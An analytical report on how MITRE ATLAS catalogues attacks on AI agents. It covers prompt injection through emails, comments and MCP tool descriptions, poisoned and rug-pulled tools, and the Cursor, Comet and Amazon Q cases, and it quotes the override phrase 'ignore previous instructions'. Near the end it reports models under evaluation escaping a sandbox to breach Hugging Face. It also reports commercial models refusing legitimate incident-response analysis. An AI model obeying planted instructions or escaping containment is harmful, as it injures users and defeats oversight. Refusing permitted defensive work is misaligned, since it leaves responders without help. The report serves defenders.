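Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said that no customer had been harmed. The attack closely resembles the Bard exercise of 2023, which also relied on an approved domain that the attacker could use. Version 5.1.0 has entries for the email, the poisoned index, the indirect injection and the image. Step 1 has the weakest coverage, because LLM Prompt Obfuscation (T0068) covers hiding text from a person but doesn't mention disguising it from a filter.

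Aim Security also found the first of the two Cursor flaws, CVE-2025-54135, which became public in August 2025. Cursor keeps a settings file that lists its MCP servers and the command that starts each one. If a user had connected Cursor to a service such as Slack and asked it to summarise messages, a stranger could make it add a server to the list by putting instructions in a message. Cursor saved the suggested edit before the user accepted it and started new servers as soon as the file changed, so the attacker's command ran even if the user then rejected the edit. Modify AI Agent Configuration (T0081) fits this attack well, together with the entries on injection and tool use.

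The attack on a browsing agent also came out in August 2025. Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity, has an assistant that can open pages and act in accounts where the user is logged in. Brave, which makes a competing browser, hid instructions in a Reddit comment. When a user asked Comet to summarise the page, the assistant looked up the user's email address, requested a one-time login code, read the code in the user's Gmail account and posted the address and code in a reply to the comment. Anyone who saw the reply could then take over the user's Perplexity account. The attack works much like the Jira attack, in which the stolen data also came out in a reply, and the same entries describe it.

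### Attacks with a missing technique

Check Point, another security company, reported the second Cursor flaw, CVE-2025-54136, a few days after the first. An attacker who could edit a shared project could add a harmless MCP server to its settings, wait for a colleague to approve it, and then change the command behind the approved name. Cursor would run the new command whenever the colleague opened the project, without asking for approval again. T0081 covers the change to the settings file, but no entry covered getting approval for something harmless and then replacing it.

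Invariant Labs, an agent security company, published its attack using tool descriptions in April 2025. These descriptions were one way a stranger's text could enter the context of Dana's assistant. According to PromptRiskDB's *Data Exfiltration via Remote Poisoned MCP Tool*, the researchers hosted a tool and used its description to instruct the agent to find files containing the user's credentials and copy them into one of the tool's input fields. When the agent called the tool, the credentials went to the remote server. Version 5.1.0 covers the injected instruction and the use of a tool's inputs to carry data out, but it has no entry for an adversary who supplies the tool.

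The email company Postmark has an MCP server that lets agents send mail through its service, but it had not registered the name postmark-mcp on npm, a public library of software packages. According to PromptRiskDB's *Poisoned Postmark MCP Server Email Exfiltration*, an unknown person registered the name and published a working copy of the tool. After organisations adopted it, version 1.0.16 added malicious code that blind-copied their emails to the attacker, while the messages still arrived as normal.

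The model called an email tool for a legitimate reason, and the tool's code carried out the attack without any prompt injection. In 2025 Zenity described Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation (T0086) as an adversary using prompts to make an agent call a tool, so that entry doesn't fit this attack. The older entry on supply chain compromise covers the delivery of a malicious package, but not a tool that keeps working for its user while also serving an attacker.

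In July 2025 an attacker got code into the public repository of Amazon's Q coding extension, and Amazon shipped it to users in version 1.84.0. The code was meant to start Amazon's agent with a prompt telling it to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon replaced that version and said an error in the code had kept it from running. The supply chain, injection and tool entries in ATLAS 5.1.0 describe how the attack would have worked, but that release had no technique for the attack's purpose, destroying data through an agent's tools.

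| Attack | Nearest entries in version 5.1.0 | Coverage | Step without a fitting entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | T0093, T0070, T0051.001, T0077 | Nearly full | Wording an email to get past a filter |
| Cursor, CVE-2025-54135 | T0093, T0051.001, T0081, T0053 | Full | None |
| Comet | T0093, T0051.001, T0085.001, T0086 | Full | None |
| Cursor, CVE-2025-54136 | T0081, T0010 | Partial | Replacing a setting after approval |
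| Poisoned tool descriptions | T0051, T0086 | Partial | Putting instructions in a tool's description |
| Postmark package | T0010, T0086 | Partial | Turning a working tool malicious in an update |
| Amazon Q extension | T0010, T0051, T0053 | Partial | Destroying data through an agent |

ATLAS covered at least part of every attack, but this standard is easy to meet because nearly any attack on an assistant includes an injection or a supply chain step, and ATLAS has broad entries for both.

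In three of the four partial cases, the attacker controlled the tool or the setting that launched it, whereas the 2025 entries were mostly written for attacks in which the tool was legitimate and the model was tricked. The postmark-mcp theft dates from September 2025, the month MITRE dropped the name LLM Plugin Compromise, and the new name did not obviously cover a plugin that was itself compromised.

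### What MITRE added in 2026

MITRE's newer entries start at T0096. The table uses the created dates in MITRE's 2026.07 file where possible. For the other entries, it uses Zenity's announcement of the first update of the year and *MITRE ATLAS*, an unsigned online summary whose version numbers come mainly from Vectra AI.

| Date | Main additions |
|---|---|
| January 2026 | AI Service API (T0096), AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting (T0098), AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning (T0099), AI Agent Clickbait (T0100), Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation (T0101) |
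| 30 January and February | AI Agent (T0108), Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool (T0104), Escape to Host |
| 30 March | AI Supply Chain Rug Pull (T0109), AI Agent Tool Poisoning (T0110), AI Supply Chain Reputation Inflation (T0111), Machine Compromise (T0112) |
| 30 June | Steal Web Session Cookie (T0113), AI Service Web Interface (T0114) |
| 31 July | Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts (T0115) and three sub-techniques of T0110 |

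All of this fitted into the sixteen tactics that version 5.1.0 already had. The May 2026 release still listed sixteen, alongside 101 techniques (MITRE, 2026). The unsigned summary gives 42 case studies for version 5.4.0 of February 2026, but that figure is probably out of date, because 5.1.0 already had 42 and the same summary mentions case studies added later.

Several of the new entries cover attackers who use an AI service as a tool against someone else. The clearest case is AI Service API, which Zenity, the supplier of much of the January material, based on SesameOp. SesameOp is a backdoor (a program that gives an intruder continuing access to a computer) that exchanged commands and results with its operator through OpenAI's Assistants API, without deceiving any model. Security staff monitoring the traffic would have seen a computer communicating with OpenAI.

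The June entry, AI Service Web Interface, covers malware that communicates with an attacker through a chatbot's ordinary web page. The malware asks the chatbot to fetch an attacker-controlled address containing stolen data, then reads new commands from the reply. If the chatbot accepts visitors who haven't logged in, the provider has no account or key to cancel. MITRE advises defenders to watch instead for automated browsers and to monitor what prompts ask the service to fetch.

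T0108 covers attacks that need no malware. An adversary injects instructions into an agent already running on the victim's computer, and the agent fetches and carries out commands through its own tools. The adversary can keep control by changing the agent's memory or configuration, and can tell the agent not to mention any of this to the user. The earlier "spyware" attack on ChatGPT's memory was a limited precursor.

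AI Agent Clickbait (T0100) covers web pages designed to lure a browsing agent into clicking, copying code or opening other pages. Zenity writes that an agent may run malicious code in the user's operating system as a result. In its hypothetical example, a purchasing agent reads a supplier's page, follows instructions in the page's metadata, downloads a file and starts an internal tool to process it. The Comet attack used plain instructions in a comment, so this entry wasn't needed to cover it.

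### Which of the gaps are now closed?

| Attack | What was missing in 5.1.0 | Newer entry | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q extension | Destroying data through an agent | T0101 | Full |
| Cursor, CVE-2025-54136 | Replacing a setting after approval | T0109 | Close |
| Poisoned tool descriptions | Instructions in a tool's description | T0110.000 | Full |
| Postmark package | An update that turns a working tool malicious | T0109, T0110.001 | Full |

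By July 2026, MITRE had therefore described the missing step in all four attacks. T0109 is a close but not exact match for the Cursor attack, because it covers components that an adversary publishes and strangers adopt. In the attack Check Point described, a colleague, or someone with a colleague's access, edited a shared file. In both cases the attacker changes something that has already been approved, and the remedy is to ask for approval again after any change.

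At least two of the seven attacks, the Postmark package and Invariant's tool description, now have their own case studies. The unsigned summary also lists three case studies from January on compromised MCP servers and the deployment of a malicious agent. The malicious agent case may well be the Amazon Q attack, which would make it the third.

MITRE needed three entries to describe poisoned tools. The February entry, *Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool*, covered tools that an adversary publishes, which MITRE says "may contain an LLM Prompt Injection". That wording fits Invariant's description but not Postmark, where the harm was in the code. The March entry, T0110, covered adversaries compromising benign tools already in the agent's environment, so a tool that was malicious from the start didn't fit. *Poisoned AI Agent Tool* (T0011.002) covered the victim's agent calling such a tool.

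The July version of T0110 covers tools that are poisoned at publication, in transit or after adoption, and it has a sub-technique for each place where the poison can sit:

- *Definition and Instructions* (T0110.000) covers descriptions, parameter names, examples and other text that tells the model how to use the tool. MITRE rates it demonstrated.
- *Implementation* (T0110.001) covers the tool's code. The model doesn't have to read or follow anything malicious. MITRE rates it realized, and cites the security company Koi's report on postmark-mcp.
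- *Runtime Response* (T0110.002) covers what the tool returns after a call, such as a false error message that asks the model to do something else. MITRE rates it feasible.

The division into sub-techniques is useful because each one needs a different check. A reviewer can read a tool's description, but only if the screen shows all the text the model receives, and MITRE warns that it often doesn't. Reading the Postmark tool's description would not have helped, since only the code had changed. Responses don't exist until the tool runs, and a remote server can turn malicious after passing a review.

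A poisoned tool description can do harm even if nobody uses the tool. Programs commonly put the descriptions of all connected tools into the same context, so one tool's description can contain instructions for the model to misuse another, for instance by changing the recipient of an email. MITRE calls this tool shadowing. Its case study on Invariant's attack describes the simpler version, in which the user calls the poisoned tool. PromptRiskDB's copy labels that injection Direct, although the user never wrote or saw the instructions. Indirect would fit better, as it would for the three older cases that MITRE mislabeled.

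MITRE also made clear, as older entries had not, that a tool isn't poisoned if it correctly fetches a malicious page. The security company Backslash demonstrated this in Cursor, according to PromptRiskDB's *Data Exfiltration via an MCP Server used by Cursor*. Its researchers wrote an MCP server that read web pages, then had it read one containing a prompt injection, which could lead Cursor to run harmful commands. The tool worked as described, so this is an indirect injection under MITRE's July definition.

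The boundary will be hard to apply. An investigator who finds hostile text in a tool's reply has to work out whether the server's operator put it there or merely passed it on, and the agent's logs may look the same in both cases.

### What the Postmark case changes for defenders

The Postmark theft explains why MITRE rates T0086 as realized but T0053 as only demonstrated. PromptRiskDB's copy of T0086 lists the theft among its case studies as a September 2025 incident. The victims' own agents called the Postmark tool during normal work, so data left through a tool without an adversary having to invoke it.

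PromptRiskDB also shows more mitigations for T0086 than it had in version 5.1.0. The additions include M0028 on tool permissions, the logging of tool calls, and Segmentation of AI Agent Components (M0032), which separates the parts of an agent's workflow so that an adversary who gets hold of a tool can't use it to reach sensitive data.

Most of these would have done little against postmark-mcp. The tool's code added the extra recipient after the model had made its call, so the log would have contained only an ordinary request to send an email, and a person approving each message would have seen the same request. A limit on recipients works only if something other than the tool enforces it, such as the company's mail server, and here the mail left through an outside service. The obvious defence is to check each new version before installing it, but the attacker had planned for that by publishing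 harmless versions first. MITRE adds that installed copies can keep stealing data after the library has removed the package, so the victims had to find and delete theirs.

### Monthly releases and rapid reports

Cunningham and Dotter report that MITRE has moved ATLAS to monthly releases. The created dates support this, since most 2026 entries are dated the last day or two of a month. On a monthly schedule, a finished entry waits two weeks on average and about a month at most for release, whereas in 2024 it could have waited seven months.

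Invariant published its tool poisoning attack in April 2025. ATLAS added an entry on publishing poisoned tools about ten months later, T0110 after about twelve months, and a sub-technique that describes the attack accurately after almost sixteen. These lags were ordinary for 2025, when the median was about 15 months. Something other than the schedule caused the delay, probably the work of deciding what the entry should cover, given how much the three versions differ.

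MITRE's redating also makes the lag hard to measure. The 2026.07 file contains nearly the same text as the February entry T0104, but lists it as a sub-technique of T0115, with a created date of 31 July 2026. Anyone who calculated the lag from that file alone would overstate it by more than five months.

The other change was a faster way to analyse incidents. Cunningham and Dotter describe the first ATLAS Rapid Response Report without naming its subject, but it is probably the OpenClaw investigation of February 2026. In *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, Sundar (2026) calls the techniques that adversaries relied on "chokepoints". A defence against one of these techniques can stop more than one attack.

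OpenClaw was a fair test of the catalogue because MITRE had written most of the agent entries before the incidents. According to the unsigned summary, the investigation identified seven new techniques. If that is right, the existing entries described much of what happened but not all of it, three months after version 5.1.0. MITRE quickly added what was missing. The February entry on poisoned tools already mentions OpenClaw's own library of add-ons and cites a report of add-ons that stole cryptocurrency. So MITRE can write an entry within weeks when an incident is prominent and its own staff are investigating it. It took much longer to cover Invariant's demonstration, which had no known victims when it appeared.

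### Attacks that pass between agents

Companies increasingly connect several agents, for example one that reads incoming documents and another that makes payments. If the reading agent at Dana's company summarises a supplier's letter containing hidden instructions, those instructions may end up in the summary. The paying agent then receives the summary from an agent it has been set up to trust. A rule that blocks payments after the agent reads outside text may not apply, because the paying agent never read the letter itself.

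ATLAS has entries for the separate parts of this attack. The letter is an indirect injection and, by MITRE's definition, so is the summary. LLM Prompt Self-Replication (T0061) applies if the text contains instructions that cause it to be copied, as in the Morris II worm. Runtime Response may apply if the second agent calls the first as a tool, but only if the first is malicious or compromised. An agent that has faithfully summarised a malicious letter is neither in the usual sense.

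None of these labels covers the loss of the warning that the text came from outside. The warning is lost when one agent hands the text to another, and a case study has nowhere to record this because MITRE lists the steps in order, with a tactic and a technique for each, but not which agent took them. An entry on passing instructions between agents would be easy to write and worth having. Each company would still have to map its own handovers, which differ between systems.

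The unsigned summary compares ATLAS with OWASP's list of ten risks for agents. It rates coverage of insecure communication between agents as partial and finds no coverage of cascading failures, in which one agent's mistake spreads to others. This is weak evidence, because the same page also claims that ATLAS covers all ten categories. But the finding on cascading failures is plausible, because a cascade can start by accident, with no adversary whose behaviour MITRE could describe.

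### When no adversary directs the agent

An incident in July 2026 raised the same difficulty on a larger scale. OpenAI was using an evaluation called ExploitGym to test how well its models could attack software. According to SANS, a security training organisation, OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and had made them less likely to refuse cyber tasks. The models ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only route to a network was an internal proxy for software packages. They found and exploited a previously unknown flaw and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

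According to the security firm Elastic, the agents next obtained local files that included secret keys, then used a flaw in how templates were handled to run their own code. They gained control over more of the company's computing cluster, collected cloud credentials and moved from system to system. Investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions between roughly 9 and 13 July.

This would be easy to enter in ATLAS as a series of steps, because the matrix covers stealing credentials, gaining privileges, escaping from a sandbox and moving between systems. But the prompt injection entries, which are the core of the language-model material, don't apply, because nobody had tricked the agents.

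The rest of the framework also assumes an attacker. Every tactic's description begins "The adversary is". The "realized" rating requires a threat actor, and it isn't clear that a model under test is one. MITRE also sorts its case studies into exercises and incidents, but this one started as an exercise and became an incident.

The intrusion is still worth recording. Hugging Face had to detect and remove the intruder whether or not anyone had sent it, and a detection rule for stolen credentials works the same either way. ATLAS has always described what attackers do more than why they do it. A case study could accurately name the models as the actor and OpenAI as the operator, and it would need no new technique.

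The objection is that the most important lessons concern laboratories' decisions rather than techniques. Hugging Face could have had better defences, but the incident began when OpenAI decided which refusals to reduce and how to isolate the test. The mitigations in ATLAS are written for organisations that an adversary might attack. A laboratory planning an evaluation would look there for help only if it already saw itself as the likely source of an attack, and it would then find measures such as M0026, on narrow permissions, whose stated purpose is to limit what an adversary can do through the agent. The absence of non-adversarial failures, which the unsigned summary counts as a shortcoming of ATLAS, is better seen as a limit of scope, since the first word of the catalogue's full name is "Adversarial" and rules for how laboratories contain their own models need a different kind of document.

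The response to the break-in did reveal a problem within MITRE's scope. The Hugging Face team gave the attack data to leading commercial models and asked them to help reconstruct events, but the models refused. According to SANS, their guardrails couldn't distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. The team then rebuilt the timeline with analysis agents running on its own language model. Guardrails are among the measures that ATLAS recommends most often for language models, and a company that relies on someone else's model for its defence would benefit from finding out, before an incident, what that model will refuse to analyse.

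## Have real attackers used these techniques, and does the delay matter to defenders?

Real attackers have used some of these techniques, but most of the public evidence shows crude attempts and dates from after November 2025. In version 5.1.0, released that month, MITRE did not rate any entry on prompt injection, jailbreaks, agent tools, retrieved documents or agent memory as "realized", meaning used by a threat actor. A late entry matters little to a team that is patching a product, but it matters more to a team that measures its tests against the catalogue.

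### The ratings in version 5.1.0

The file has 140 techniques and sub-techniques. MITRE rates 41 of them realized, 81 demonstrated and 18 feasible. The table separately shows the 40 entries on injection, tools, retrieved documents and memory.

| Subject | Feasible | Demonstrated | Realized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, jailbreaks and the steps around them | 3 | 13 | 0 |
| Agent tools | 0 | 10 | 0 |
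| Retrieved documents | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Memory, thread and configuration | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| All other entries | 14 | 45 | 41 |

About 18 of the 41 realized entries are ordinary steps in a break-in, such as scanning a network, using a stolen account or finding Unsecured Credentials (T0055). Another nine, including Publish Poisoned Models (T0058) and Embed Malware (T0018.002), concern tampered models, software and data. In Embed Malware, an adversary hides code in a model file that may otherwise work as expected. In Corrupt AI Model (T0076), the adversary damages such a file so that a security scanner can't read it, though the hidden code may still run before the file fails to load.

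Criminals can carry out most of these attacks without knowing how a language model behaves. The summary of a September 2025 talk by Christina Liaghati of MITRE shows the same pattern. Her examples of recent malicious attacks included some on the systems that host AI rather than on the model itself. Two more of the realized entries cover attackers who use generative AI as a tool, including to make deepfakes. Judging by the ratings, attackers used these models as tools before they started attacking the models themselves.

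MITRE doesn't explain where it looks for evidence, but the ratings seem to follow ATLAS's own case studies. No case study includes the Triggered variant of prompt injection, the Serverless sub-technique or Credentials from AI Agent Configuration (T0083), and MITRE rates all three feasible. It also rates Command and Scripting Interpreter (T0050) feasible, although intruders run commands through PowerShell and Unix shells all the time. That rating makes sense only if MITRE counts only the attacks on AI systems that it has recorded. An entry on injection would therefore become realized when somebody writes up a real incident, which may be long after it happened.

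Cunningham and Dotter write that a new filter on the ATLAS website lets users "better prioritize emerging versus mature threats" by rating. Filtering version 5.1.0 for realized techniques would have hidden all 40 entries in the first four rows. Prioritizing by rating was defensible advice for a small team in November 2025, because exposed keys and malicious files were what criminals were known to exploit. It becomes bad advice if ATLAS doesn't update the ratings after criminals change their methods.

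MITRE has since raised at least four of the 40: prompt injection (T0051), its Direct variant, Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation (T0086) and, according to PromptRiskDB's *LLM Prompt Crafting*, prompt crafting (T0065). T0065 would naturally rise with T0051, because attackers usually write a prompt before injecting it.

### Injected web pages

Google searched for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, the archive gave Google 2 to 3 billion pages a month. SecurityWeek reports that Google first looked for known patterns of injection text, then had its Gemini model assess the matches, and finally had people review the results.

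Discarding harmless matches was the hard part. Google reports that many of the injections it found were examples in research papers, educational posts and security articles, so a simple count of pages containing "ignore previous instructions" would measure interest in the subject more than attacks.

Among the rest, Google mostly found site owners who seemed to be experimenting or playing pranks, according to Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*. A few hostile pages told any AI assistant reading them to delete all the files on the user's computer, though Google thought these simple commands were unlikely to work. Google found few of the advanced methods that researchers have published, and concluded that attackers were not yet using them on a large scale.

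Google's method probably makes attackers look less capable than they are, because a search for known patterns finds people who copy them and can miss attackers who don't. The EchoLeak email, for example, got past a filter built to spot injections. Google also limited its search to static pages such as blogs, forums and comment sections, and left social media for a later study. A public web archive doesn't include email, support tickets or private documents, yet in nine of the eleven ATLAS case studies where a model took in planted text, the text came from somewhere other than a web page.

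The security company Forcepoint published its findings the same week. Its researchers searched publicly accessible websites, using alerts for typical injection phrases, and found live payloads. This confirms that people are attempting these attacks, but neither search shows that an assistant obeyed planted instructions and harmed its user.

AI Productivity's *Palo Alto Networks Finds Prompt Injection Attacks Actively Weaponized Across the Web* reports that Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, found a website that in December 2025 used 24 injection methods at once to get past an AI system that reviews advertisements. Using so many suggests that the operator didn't know which would work. OffSeq's *Web-Based Indirect Prompt Injection Observed in the Wild*, another summary of the same research, also describes attempts to manipulate search rankings through AI agents.

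In their summaries, AI Productivity calls the attacks widespread, while OffSeq writes that no known exploits are currently widespread. Both say real attackers are involved, which is all that a realized rating requires. An analyst could also file the advertising case under Evade AI Model (T0015), the old entry for fooling a classifier, which MITRE already rated as realized in version 5.1.0.

Academic researchers have also started to measure the problem. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study how common web pages containing injected prompts are, how they work and what their makers want.

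### Evidence on memory, and a number that is easy to misread

The public evidence for poisoned memory is thinner. According to the unsigned online summary of ATLAS, Microsoft confirmed the technique (T0080) in the wild in February 2026. The summary gives no count or description of the incidents, so it alone supports the claim that somebody has tried this outside a laboratory, but not how often.

A much larger number comes from GreyNoise, a company whose honeypots (decoy systems that record whoever attacks them) captured 91,403 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026, according to a post by Zenity on SecuritySenses. This figure is not a count of prompt injections. The sessions included two campaigns that systematically mapped AI deployments, which is good evidence of interest in AI systems but belongs under Active Scanning (T0006), another entry already rated realized.

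ATT&CK, which MITRE bases on real-world observations, added AI-focused techniques in its October 2026 release. The release also includes a campaign in which attackers used AI to help breach Mexican government infrastructure. The attackers did not target AI in that campaign.

### Do the ratings trail the evidence?

ATLAS's ratings lag behind the evidence for indirect prompt injection. The Unit 42 case dates from December 2025, but PromptRiskDB's copy of ATLAS from the spring of 2026 still rated the Indirect variant "demonstrated", one level below the Direct variant. The evidence from the web supports the opposite order, because every planted page is an indirect injection.

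Mislabelled cases may partly explain the Direct variant's higher rating. PromptRiskDB lists a February 2026 exercise against OpenClaw as an example of the Direct variant, but HiddenLayer put the malicious text on a web page, and the description itself calls this an indirect injection. This case doesn't explain the higher rating, because an exercise can't justify a rating of "realized", but it shows that the mislabelling in the older case studies has continued.

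The ratings were closer to the truth in November 2025, since most of the evidence came later. The main exceptions are two incidents from that year. The first was the Amazon Q attack in July, in which the destructive prompt probably never reached a model. But MITRE defines a realized technique as one that a threat actor has used in a real incident, and doesn't mention success. Read literally, that definition could have let MITRE rate prompt injection as realized when it introduced the ratings that September, though a cautious editor could reasonably have waited for an attack that worked.

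The other incident, the theft of email through a fake Postmark tool, succeeded. It happened in September 2025, the same month MITRE created T0086 and rated it "demonstrated".

These incidents also allow a comparison between MITRE's entries and the attackers, where the lags of about 15 months measured MITRE against researchers.

| Attack outside research | Date | Entry for its distinctive step | Date of entry | Entry came |
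|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web page aimed at AI ad review | December 2025 | Indirect injection (T0051.001) | October 2023 | about 26 months before |
| Poisoned assistant memory | February 2026 | Memory (T0080.000) | September 2025 | at least 4 months before |
| Destructive prompt in Amazon's extension | July 2025 | Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation (T0101) | January 2026 | about 6 months after |
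| Postmark tool | September 2025 | AI Supply Chain Rug Pull (T0109) | March 2026 | 6 to 7 months after |

In the first two cases, ATLAS added its entry after researchers had described the technique but before criminals were known to use it. The other two attacks came through the software supply chain, which criminals already knew how to exploit, and MITRE had no entry ready for them. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, and the dates in the second column are only the earliest known ones. Someone may have poisoned an assistant's memory in 2024, for example, without anybody noticing.

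### Why a delay might cost little

MITRE set out to record documented behaviour, and documentation takes time. An entry written the day after a blog post would rest on one researcher's account of one product, and might describe a quirk that the vendor removes a week later.

Publishing entries too quickly also produces bad identifiers that have to be changed later. When MITRE moved its February 2026 entry on poisoned tools from T0104 to a place under T0115, anyone who had used the old number in a test plan had to update it or keep a reference that no longer matched the current file.

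Defenders also have faster sources of urgent news. Slack announced a patch one day after PromptArmor published its attack, while MITRE took 406 days to publish its entry on the theft of the key. The delay did not hurt companies that used Slack, because only Slack could fix the product.

An identifier doesn't bring a defence with it either. MITRE D3FEND's *LLM Prompt Crafting* lists no artifacts, like its pages on other ATLAS entries.

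### Why it might cost a lot

Unlike an advisory for a single product, a catalogue can help defenders of other products learn from an attack. The 2023 attack on Google's Bard and the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot both got data out through an approved domain. MITRE covered the method in April 2025, two months before EchoLeak became public. An entry in early 2024 would have given Microsoft's testers over a year to look for the gap. Nobody can know whether they would have looked, and they could have read about the Bard attack on the researcher's blog, but a security team can work through a catalogue more easily than through every blog.

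The stronger argument is that people build tests, rules and audits directly from the catalogue. Several public examples show this happening:

- *Security tests.* TaoQ AI's *MITRE ATLAS Mapping* documents a tool that attacks agents to find their weaknesses. Every attack in it carries ATLAS identifiers. For example, a simple attempt to override an agent's instructions has T0051, T0051.000, T0054 and T0065. The tool ai-blackteam likewise maps every attack to identifiers from version 5.4.0.
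- *Detection rules.* A detection rule is a query that searches a company's logs for signs of an attack and raises an alert. A repository of such rules, probably Elastic's, holds a complete copy of the version 5.1.0 data file.
- *Shared threat reports.* The copy of ATLAS in MISP lets organisations that exchange reports use the same labels. Vectra AI notes that ATLAS also comes in STIX 2.1, a standard format that security software can import automatically.
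- *Audits.* The unsigned summary cites a 2026 proposal for grading the security of AI agents, which ties its categories to ATLAS techniques. From the third level up, an organisation must support its grade with evidence tagged by identifier.
- *Response plans.* Intrinsec's *Enterprise LLM Threat Atlas* (2026), a guide from a security firm, combines real incidents and MITRE mappings with monitoring requirements and playbooks for suspected prompt injection and data theft.

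Purchasing checklists may work the same way, but companies rarely publish them, so there is little to go on.

### Labels and yardsticks

The people in these examples use identifiers in two ways, and delay affects each use differently. Some use an identifier as a label. A tester learns of an attack, writes a test and then attaches whichever identifier fits best. The tools for attacking agents seem to work this way, since each attack has its own name and may carry several identifiers. If the right entry doesn't exist yet, the tester can use a broader one such as T0051 and correct it later. A late entry therefore doesn't hold up the test and adds only a few minutes of editing.

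Others use the catalogue to measure test coverage, so a missing entry can hide a missing test. TaoQ AI's tool has a dashboard that shows how many ATLAS techniques its attacks cover, with emphasis on 14 agent techniques from the autumn 2025 release. Such a dashboard can show that nobody has tested for data theft through an agent's tools, because ATLAS lists that technique as T0086. In November 2025 it could not have shown a missing test for poisoned tool descriptions, because ATLAS did not yet list them, although Invariant Labs had published the attack in April. A team could have tested every listed agent technique and still been vulnerable to that attack, and an auditor who asked for evidence by ATLAS identifier would also have missed the gap.

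The detection rules probably fall between the two. The stored data file lets the maintainers tag their rules consistently, but a rule writer who relies on that copy can't use any number above T0095. A rule that detects changes to a tool's code after approval would have to go under a broader entry. The file doesn't show how many rules have tags, or whether anyone wrote a rule because an entry existed. An alert works equally well under an imprecise label, but a manager who counts alerts by technique will get the wrong totals.

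On this evidence, delays in publishing entries do little harm to urgent response or labelling, but they do matter for coverage reports and audits, which MITRE's own filter and the proposed grading scheme encourage. The extent of the harm is unknown, because no published incident shows a victim who would have escaped if an entry had appeared sooner.

Faster publishing by MITRE would remove only part of the delay, because users also have to update their copies of ATLAS. The rules repository holds data from November 2025, and the ai-blackteam documentation refers to the February 2026 version, which came out before the March entries on poisoned tools. Even with monthly releases, a company may be testing against a list that is many months old, and readers of its coverage report can't tell unless the report gives the ATLAS version.
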